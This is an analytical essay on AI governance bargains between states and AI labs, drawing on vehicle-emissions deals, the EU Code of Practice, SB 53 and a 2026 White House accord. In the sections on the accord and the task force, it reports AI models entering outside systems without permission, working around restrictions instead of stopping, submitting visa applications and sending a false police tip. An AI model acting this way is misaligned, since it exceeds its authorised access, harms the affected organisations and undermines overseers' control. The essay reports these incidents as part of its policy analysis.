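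California can set its own vehicle standards if EPA grants a waiver, and other states can then copy them. The state wrote greenhouse gas limits in 2004, and 13 states followed, but the Bush administration refused the waiver. Carmakers sued to stop the limits and lost in two federal courts. The Supreme Court also ruled that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The new president, Barack Obama, was likely to grant the waiver, and General Motors and Chrysler were surviving on federal money. The carmakers therefore had poor alternatives to a negotiated deal.

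Carmakers dropped their lawsuits and accepted national limits equivalent to about 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. California agreed to treat any car that met the federal standard as meeting its own. The federal government granted California's waiver, and its two responsible agencies issued matching rules. Each carmaker could then design one fleet for the whole country. AI labs hope to get similar uniformity through federal preemption, but the carmakers got it without any state losing its powers.

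As with the negotiated rules, outsiders sued. Car dealers and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged the waiver, and other industries challenged EPA's new rules. This time, the main regulated companies supported the agency in court. The standards ran for their full term, model years 2012 to 2016.

That term ended just before the White House changed parties, so the bargain never faced the hardest test of durability. A second deal, made in 2011, did face it. Thirteen carmakers accepted limits for 2017 to 2025 that would nominally reach 54.5 miles per gallon. Because nobody could predict technology and fuel prices so far ahead, EPA promised to review the later targets by April 2018. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the outgoing administration finished the review more than a year early and left the targets unchanged. Carmakers protested and asked the new administration to reopen the review.

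The administration went further than the carmakers wanted. It proposed to freeze the standards, and in 2019 it withdrew California's waiver. Seventeen carmakers had asked it to compromise with California because they feared years of lawsuits and a divided market. In 2020 the administration settled on standards that tightened by 1.5 percent a year.

### Carmakers that signed with California

Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen made their own deal with California in July 2019, and Volvo joined them. In contracts signed the next year, they promised to cut emissions from their new cars nationwide by 3.7 percent a year until model year 2026. In return, they got some certainty about the country's largest car market and more lenient terms than the original standards, which let them reach the 2025 target about a year late.

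Cuts of 3.7 percent a year add up to about 17 percent over five years, while cuts of 1.5 percent add up to about 7. The contracts required much larger cuts from these companies than federal law did. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies and closed it in early 2020 without taking action. Three other automakers, General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, sided with the administration in court. General Motors changed sides within weeks of Joe Biden's election.

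Biden's EPA restored stricter federal standards in 2021 and the waiver in 2022. In June 2025, Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking California's permission for several newer rules, including one phasing out most sales of new petrol cars by 2035. California sued. In February 2026, EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. States and environmental groups challenged that too. By then, the contracts signed in 2020 had reached their last model year.

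Freeman and Langbein's participants valued negotiation partly because it built trust. In the car industry, any trust the talks built did not stop companies from seeking better terms under a friendlier government. But cars take years to design, so policy that changes with each election is costly even for companies that dislike strict limits. Carmakers therefore have reason to want a party other than the federal government to hold them to stable, moderate limits. California could do so only because federal law had long given it unusual powers.

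### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. For the most capable models, these include assessing and reducing severe risks, protecting the model from theft and reporting serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice.

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a thousand people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups commented on three drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the lead drafters, and campaigners objected to this extra access. The drafters decided what to write, so they didn't need unanimous agreement, as an American committee would. The Commission published the final Code in July 2025 and, together with the member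 states, approved it as adequate a few weeks later.

Companies had reason to help finish the Code, because the Commission could impose common rules if it was not ready or not good enough by August 2025. Swedish employers and unions settled in 1938 under a similar threat.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs it must say in advance which risks it will accept, give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, and report serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days. It must also let independent outsiders evaluate the model unless, for example, it can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or it can't find a qualified evaluator.

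Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's duties. The AI Office said it would focus on whether signatories were following the Code, and would treat those that fell short in the first year as acting in good faith if they were trying to comply. Signatories' commitments may also reduce any fine. A company that refuses to sign has to prove compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

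OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the others, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal only changed how it must show compliance.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but did not propose changing the 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models. A fine can now reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is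 higher, so a company with sales of €200 billion could be fined up to €6 billion. By early December 2026, the Code had been backed by fines for only four months, which is too short to show how firmly the Commission will use them.

### Separating the negotiation from the law

In each of these cases, a law already gave the state power over the companies before anyone sat down to talk.

| Arrangement | What negotiation added | What the law supplied |
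|---|---|---|
| EPA's negotiated rules | Shared information and trades between issues | Penalties, coverage of firms that did not take part, and a rule if talks failed |
| Car deals of 2009 and 2011 | One national standard and an end to the carmakers' lawsuits | EPA's authority and California's right to seek a waiver |
| California's contracts | Limits stricter than the federal ones | Courts to enforce the contracts, and the prospect of California's own standards |
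| EU Code of Practice | Detailed duties and an accepted way to meet them | Fines, duties for companies that refuse to sign, and a fallback if the Code failed |

Both sides gained from all four bargains, at least at first. The car deals were weak mainly because the federal government could not bind its successors, and the carmakers split once a new government offered easier terms. The EU's AI Act is harder to reverse, because amending it takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the Parliament and most member states. Still, the Commission proposed a delay just 15 months after the Act entered into force.

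Carmakers' breaches were fairly visible because regulators could test the same car models themselves, even though laboratory tests differed from real driving. Under the Code, the AI Office starts from what a company chooses to report. The Act lets the Office demand documents and evaluate AI models itself, but it needs enough skilled staff to notice when a report leaves something out.

The penalties for a breach came almost entirely from the law, and whoever controls the law can remove them. In 2025 Congress left the separate federal fuel economy standards in law but cut the penalty for missing them to zero.

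Adjustment was the hardest condition to meet without giving one side control. The 2011 car deal sensibly included a review, since it was meant to last until 2025. But a single agency ran the review, so one administration could hurry it and the next could reverse it. The EU expects to update the Code at least every two years, and AI models can change a great deal in that time. More frequent updates would keep the duties relevant but reduce the predictability that companies signed up for. An independent panel with a fixed schedule might ease the problem, provided neither the Commission nor the companies could choose a date that suited them.

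## What have AI labs and governments agreed so far, and have they kept it?

Unlike the European code, the first commitments by American labs had no law behind them. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. These included letting outside experts look for dangerous flaws in their models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

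The Biden administration offered no regulatory relief in return for these pledges. It announced that it would still prepare an executive order and seek legislation, so the pledges were not a safety bargain.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on how well public evidence showed they had kept the eight promises. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. The scores may understate what companies did, because a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about security.

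At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a more demanding promise to publish how they measured the risks of their most advanced models and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The number of signatories later rose to 20. CSIS reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded how well the companies kept their promises, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading labs a C or worse.

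Companies faced few consequences for falling short of their commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google disagreed, and it faced no penalty because the promise didn't include one.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model is also weaker than it looks, because each company decides how much risk is too much and can change its mind. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards ready. It argued that stopping alone while others continued would not make the world safer. That may be true, but it means that even the lab with the best grade would not keep a burdensome promise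 unless its rivals showed similar restraint.

### How California got from SB 1047 to SB 53

California tried to back promises like these with penalties. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Anthropic won some amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

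Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The table compares the two bills with the final version of New York's RAISE Act.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
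| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required every year | Labs disclose whether they use them | Labs disclose whether they use them |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
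| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 53, large labs must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Much of this was already common practice. Anthropic, the most willing lab, had proposed a similar law in 2025, but CSIS notes that its proposal left out security measures, so SB 53 required a little more than Anthropic had offered.

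Labs avoided the shutdown duty and the audits. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The law also stops California cities and counties from writing their own rules on the same risks. The state can let labs report incidents through an equivalent federal scheme.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, though it said it would prefer a federal law. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked Newsom to treat a lab as complying with state rules if the lab had signed the EU Code or agreed to federal testing. Meta set up a fund to support Californian candidates who favoured light regulation. OpenAI and Meta both spoke well of the law after it passed, which makes them consenters at most in Korpi's terms. SB 53 was close to a bargain with Anthropic, but the other labs mainly tolerated it.

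The fines are small for a lab with $10 billion in yearly sales, which takes in $1 million in less than an hour. A public finding that a lab had broken the law might cost it more in lawsuits and lost customers, but only the state's attorney general can seek the fine.

A lab also writes the framework it must follow. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The dispute shows a weakness in the law, because a lab can reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework.

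The law's coverage is also uncertain. CSIS cites estimates that only three models, all from xAI and OpenAI, had passed the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations by May 2026. Anthropic has published a compliance framework under the law, though the estimates include none of its models. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, because developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computation. From 2027 a state department will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

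### What New York gave up

New York's legislature passed a stronger RAISE Act in June 2025 than the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. The June version banned labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, removed the ban, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Earlier versions had also protected whistleblowers.

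Some changes made the rules stricter for the labs. The final text defines a catastrophe as 50 deaths instead of 100, and it covers the risk that developers lose control of a model. New York also kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, while California usually allows 15 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed, while calling for a federal law. Yet a month earlier, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced that it would spend to defeat Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly. A legislator who negotiated the text with OpenAI might reasonably question whether its support was reliable. The act takes effect in January 2027, so labs have not yet had to comply.

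The labs' success against audits did not last. Illinois approved a law in 2026, SB 315, that makes outside evaluation compulsory.

### Where federal preemption stands

A federal law could still override all three state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress, signing an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would displace present and future state rules.

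Congress has not passed a single national rule, and the serious federal bills under discussion in early December would leave stronger state laws in place. Duball reports that at the end of September, House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed the principles a House task force had worked out earlier, saying new technology had made them "obsolete". The labs have therefore accepted duties in several states without getting the national rule that many of them wanted in return.

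### The White House accord of September 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that models had reached computer systems outside their tests. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude entered other organisations' systems without permission. On September 29, Trump met the heads of the leading companies and signed an agreement with them.

The agreement's text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The second name follows an order he signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

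Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the pledges of 2023 and 2024, did not sign this one. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

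1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
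4. An independent committee of the company's board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

Banks arrange their risk controls in a similar way, but supervisors can inspect a bank and punish it. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", includes no penalties. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

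The third layer, outside evaluation, is surprising because six companies promised it voluntarily a year after legislators in California and New York had dropped it as a legal requirement. The companies may have agreed partly because the accord leaves them in charge of the details. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), they can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also brought in outside auditors, with no clear effect.

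Some labs would have to change very little to adopt some of the layers. OpenAI, for example, set up an independent safety committee of its board in 2024. A company with no similar committee, or one whose founder dominates the board, would have to change more.

The government made no written promise in return. But *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If the companies signed because they expected to escape new rules, the accord was an unspoken bargain. Neither side could hold the other to such a bargain, and they might not agree on its terms. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says Trump's AI adviser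 David Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished".

### The task force and Claude's visa applications

Within a week, Trump had announced a body to deal with the companies. The director of national intelligence would lead it, and Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would also take part (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the defence official who had negotiated with Anthropic before the Department of War excluded the company.

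Its first case also involved Anthropic. On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most of the incidents, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

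A State Department spokesman said that a test model had submitted visa applications. In another case, Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July. The site's filters marked the tip as spam, and the police didn't learn what had happened until two months later, a delay they called "unacceptable".

According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not specify a penalty.

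The Philadelphia case came before the accord, so it was not a breach. But it shows how slowly incidents can come to light, even at a lab that chooses to publish them. The affected agencies could not easily have worked out that a model was responsible.

Whether labs report promptly will depend on how the government treats those that do. Suppose reporting an incident costs a lab *R* in bad publicity and repairs, while hiding it costs *H* if someone finds out, which happens with probability *q*. The lab does better by reporting when

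*R* < *q* × *H*.

If *R* is $5 million and *H* is $20 million, the lab should report whenever the chance of discovery is above one in four. If officials also punish labs that come forward, raising *R* to $10 million, the chance has to be above one in two. The government can encourage reporting by making concealment more expensive, but singling out the lab that disclosed the most would discourage it. After what had happened to Anthropic earlier in the year, even a warning without a stated penalty could frighten a lab.

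The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Clayton will help run a working group on the accord and that Michael will build a system for labs to report hacks and other problems early. The White House says the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

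### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. SpaceX now represented xAI, which it had bought earlier that year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes what each company agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
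| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these deadlines had arrived by December 6, so nobody could yet say whether a company had kept its commitments. Some companies may have done part of the work early. Anthropic and OpenAI had already given outside evaluators access to their work that autumn, and the accord allows an evaluator in place of an auditor. But the accord calls for a check on whether the company's controls work, and an evaluator who studies what a model can do may not be checking that.

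Journalists should be able to check most of the December commitments, since a company can name its auditor and publish its roadmap. It will be harder to learn whether the commitments make any difference. They set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The last commitment is weaker still, because a company that only has to "aim" to hold a meeting can miss the date and claim to have tried. The companies also set their own minimum standards, and low standards will be easy to meet.

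### How the agreements do on the five tests

| Agreement | Both gain | Bind members | See breaches | Breaches cost more than they gain | Adjust terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Labs gained only goodwill | Labs yes, later governments no | Only what companies published | No | No procedure |
| Seoul pledges, 2024 | Labs gained only goodwill | Labs only while rivals kept pace | Partly, through published frameworks | No | Each lab alone |
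| SB 53, from 2026 | Yes, compared with SB 1047 | Large labs yes, but Congress could override the state | Partly, mostly through the labs' own reports | Rarely | Slowly, by a new law |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, compared with the June 2025 version | As for SB 53 | Untested | Rarely | Slowly, by a new law |
| White House accord, 2026 | Yes, if it spares labs a law | Six companies, but not Congress or the states | Officials perhaps, the public hardly | Only if officials retaliate | Yes, through regular meetings |

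SB 53 has the clearest duties but small fines. The accord's duties are loose, but the administration has shown that it can do a lab great harm. Officials may therefore get quick cooperation without a penalty clause. But the companies cannot know what would count as a breach, and the pressure could disappear if the president or the political mood changes.

Private lawsuits may impose some of the costs that existing agreements do not. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI in a California court over its models' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely mainly on a state computer-crime law. If they win, labs would have a financial reason to contain their models, and neither the White House nor a state regulator could waive it.

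### A first step or a substitute for law?

Supporters of the accord can point out that labs promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and within two years California, New York and the EU required them by law. CSIS found that state laws succeeded when they mirrored what the industry was already doing. If six companies are paying auditors by next year, a legislature that wants to require audits should meet less resistance. The accord also got all six companies to accept outside checks while Congress was passing nothing. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but acknowledges that it leaves questions open.

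The drawback of this route to regulation is that if legislators mostly enact what labs already do, the labs in practice decide how strict the law will be. The duties that would have forced labs to change most, such as the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, never became law.

Critics think the accord helps labs avoid a law. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the dangers. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model supports part of this criticism. With a president who opposed new rules, a little restraint from the labs could be enough to prevent a law.

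However, the timing makes it hard to blame the accord for the lack of a law. In early September, sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that a bill from senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had already stalled by the morning of September 29, hours before the accord was signed.

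A separate attempt by Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, failed at about the same time. In July he had proposed compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before deployment (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). On September 24 he was reported to be planning to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring tests before release (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). A Republican objection blocked his AI safety bill, and by October 1 he was promising to keep trying (*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Because one objection could stop the bill, it was unlikely to pass that week with or without an accord.

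Efforts to legislate continued after the accord, and by December members of Congress were discussing three serious bills. The companies set their deadlines at about the same time. That timing is consistent with the idea that firms offer more when a law looks more likely, but the task force's 120-day limit could explain it just as well.

The labs' behaviour in 2027 will be better evidence. By then they should have the teams, auditors and board committees they promised, so a law requiring the same four layers would add little to their costs and would mainly take away their freedom to drop them. Whether a lab supported or fought such a law would show whether it had meant the accord as a start or had valued being able to change its mind.

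## Can a bargain survive when one side is gaining power?

A lab that keeps its promises in 2027 may want different terms in 2030 if its models can do far more and the government has come to rely on them. German employers kept to the Stinnes-Legien agreement only while they feared revolution. Officials who expect a lab to behave the same way have a reason to confront it now, while the government is still stronger.

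Fearon worked out this argument for states considering preventive war. In his account, a declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, rather than, as people often suppose, a later attack. The two sides may agree exactly on how strong each is and will be. The rising side would gladly promise to stay moderate to avoid a fight, but nobody can hold it to that promise.

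Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extended the argument to any two parties who divide a stream of benefits, cannot commit to future shares, and can each use force or some other power to lock in a share at some loss. One of his examples of why parties cannot commit comes from domestic politics, where one Congress cannot bind another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to rival states developing advanced AI. Applying it to a state and a lab is an inference.

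### When waiting costs the state too much

Suppose a state and a lab divide one unit of control over the lab's models in each period. They can share it by agreement or fight over it in the courts, the legislature and the press. The winner of a fight gets the whole unit from then on. The lab's chance of winning is *q*<sub>1</sub> now and *q*<sub>2</sub> from the next period onwards. Fighting reduces the state's payoff by *c*<sub>S</sub> and the lab's by *c*<sub>L</sub>, measured in units of one period's stake. With a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, one unit in every period is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 today.

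Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be 0.3 and let a fight cost each side 1. If they fight now, the state can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and the lab 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. A permanent split of 65 to 35 would give them 6.5 and 3.5, so both would prefer it to a fight.

Now suppose the lab's chance of winning will rise to 0.7 in the next period. It could then expect 6 from a fight, so it would no longer accept 3.5. From then on, it would leave the state at most 4, which is worth 3.6 today. Even if the lab gave up the current period's entire stake, the state would get only 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. The state does better by fighting now for an expected 6, although both sides would prefer the 65–35 split if someone could hold them to it.

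If the lab's chance of winning rises only to 0.5, it can expect 4 from a later fight, so it can credibly promise to leave the state 6, which is worth 5.4 today. Adding the current period's stake brings the state's total to 6.4, so a deal is possible.

In general, the state prefers to fight now if

(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *δ*) − *c*<sub>S</sub> > 1 + *δ* [(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − *δ*) + *c*<sub>L</sub>].

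Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δq*<sub>2</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub> > (1 − *δ*)(*c*<sub>S</sub> + *δc*<sub>L</sub>).

The left side grows with the lab's gain in power, and the right side grows with the losses from conflict. In the example, the right side is 0.19. The left side is 0.15 if the lab's chance rises to 0.5 and 0.33 if it rises to 0.7. The deal becomes impossible once the lab's chance rises above about 0.54, because the left side then exceeds the right.

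This calculation favors the state by assuming that the lab will later take only what it could have won by fighting. In Fearon's version, the rising side sets all the later terms and leaves its rival just enough to prevent a fight. Then even a rise to 0.5 rules out a deal, because the state could expect only 4 from the next period on, instead of 6, lowering its total today to 4.6. So it matters a lot who will write the next agreement. A legislature that can still draft and pass the next law is better placed than Fearon's declining state, even if the lab has become harder to beat.

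### Speed, patience and large concessions

Power can shift a long way without a fight if it shifts slowly. Suppose the lab's chance of winning a fight rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in four equal steps instead of one. The lab could give the state the whole stake for four periods and 40 percent afterwards. That deal is worth 6.06 to the state today, slightly more than fighting, and neither side would gain by starting a fight at any later point.

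Patience makes this kind of bargain harder to sustain, whereas in repeated games it helps to sustain cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.5, the state would accept a deal even if the lab's chance of winning rose to 0.7, because it would care much less about the terms it had to accept later. An official who faces an election next year may therefore sign an agreement that a more patient official would refuse. In another version of Powell's model, conflict destroys a fixed fraction of everything the parties are dividing. If it destroys a fifth, very patient parties fight when the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points.

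Some concessions also shift power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, since whoever held that territory was better placed for the next war. Permission to automate AI research could also shift power, because a lab might use it to get far enough ahead to demand more. In the models Powell discusses, a series of small concessions need not lead to a fight, but a single large one can. A state unsure about such a permission therefore has a reason to grant it in stages.

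The model probably overstates how much a state gains by fighting early, because it assumes that the winner keeps everything for good. In the United States, a strict law might last only until the next administration reverses it, as happened with vehicle standards. A lab that has grown strong can campaign for repeal, or make itself so useful that officials are reluctant to enforce the law against it.

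### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain," in which power shifts the other way. A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine has to offer generous terms, because the company has the money and expertise and could go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move the mine elsewhere, and the risk that justified the generous terms has passed, so the government asks for more.

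Chile's Congress voted unanimously in July 1971 to nationalise the large copper mines that American companies had developed. The government then reduced the compensation by what it regarded as excess profits, so the owners of the biggest mines received nothing until a later government paid them.

A company that foresees this may not invest. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines to see how governments reassure such companies. They concluded that private investors could trust quite different political systems if there were limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing those limits, and institutions that enforced both.

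Britain's case is the most useful for safety bargains because a British government with a majority can change almost any statute. The government wrote British Telecom's price limits into the company's licence, which the regulator could change only if the company agreed or if a separate competition body investigated and found that the public interest required it. Jamaica's telephone licence set a range for the company's return on equity. Such terms are less flexible than a regulator's judgement, but Levy and Spiller thought they were worth it in countries where governments could easily rewrite the law.

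### Which way is power moving?

Labs resemble Vernon's mining companies in some ways. They depend on data centres that can't be moved, and they have promised to pay for many more. In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. If a government delayed Anthropic's releases, the company would lose sales while much of that spending still came due.

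In the worked example, raising the lab's cost of conflict from 1 to 3 makes a deal possible even when the lab's chance of winning rises to 0.7, because the right side of the condition becomes 0.37. But the commitments would also raise the state's cost of conflict. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers, their lenders and their workers would suffer too and would complain to the government.

A data centre also loses value faster than a copper mine because its chips age within a few years, and the lab has to keep training new models. Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, found in 1987 that the obsolescing bargain did not describe manufacturing in developing countries well, where firms could keep bringing in new technology that their hosts wanted. Labs are more like those manufacturers than like mining companies. Cloud companies also own many of the data centres and could rent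 them to another lab, so power over a data centre does not always give a state power over the lab that uses it.

Growing capability gives a lab more bargaining power mainly when its rivals can't match it, because otherwise the government can switch suppliers. Progress by the whole industry may therefore give an individual lab little extra power. Governments can also use the models themselves, including to regulate.

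I expect the labs' debts and fixed investments to keep them fairly dependent on states for the next few years. The greater danger to a bargain is that one lab automates much of its research and quickly pulls far ahead. That would be the large, rapid shift in power that Powell's condition describes, and terms that only reflected the balance of power at signing would probably not survive it.

The parties may also disagree about who is gaining power. If each expects to be stronger next year, neither has a reason to start a preventive fight, but each would rather wait than sign an agreement now.

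### When the terms go out of date

Technology can make the terms of a deal obsolete even if neither side gains power. California's SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to decide which developers it covers. In its guide to the act, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected that cheaper computing could push more models over the threshold and bring more developers under the law.

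In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning, the training stage that follows a model's initial training on text. The post called this very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's claim covered only "most" of the models, so the Claude models Mythos and Fable could have used more.

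SB 53 covers Anthropic if the company has trained even one model above the threshold. But the law requires a report only for each new model above the threshold, so Anthropic could release several highly capable models below it without having to report on them.

According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the former White House adviser argued on November 30 that a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would burden smaller developers and help the richest labs. He estimated that leading models used roughly 10<sup>27</sup>. Four days later, Kaplan stated that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that. People were debating the threshold without knowing how much computation the leading models used, because only the labs knew.

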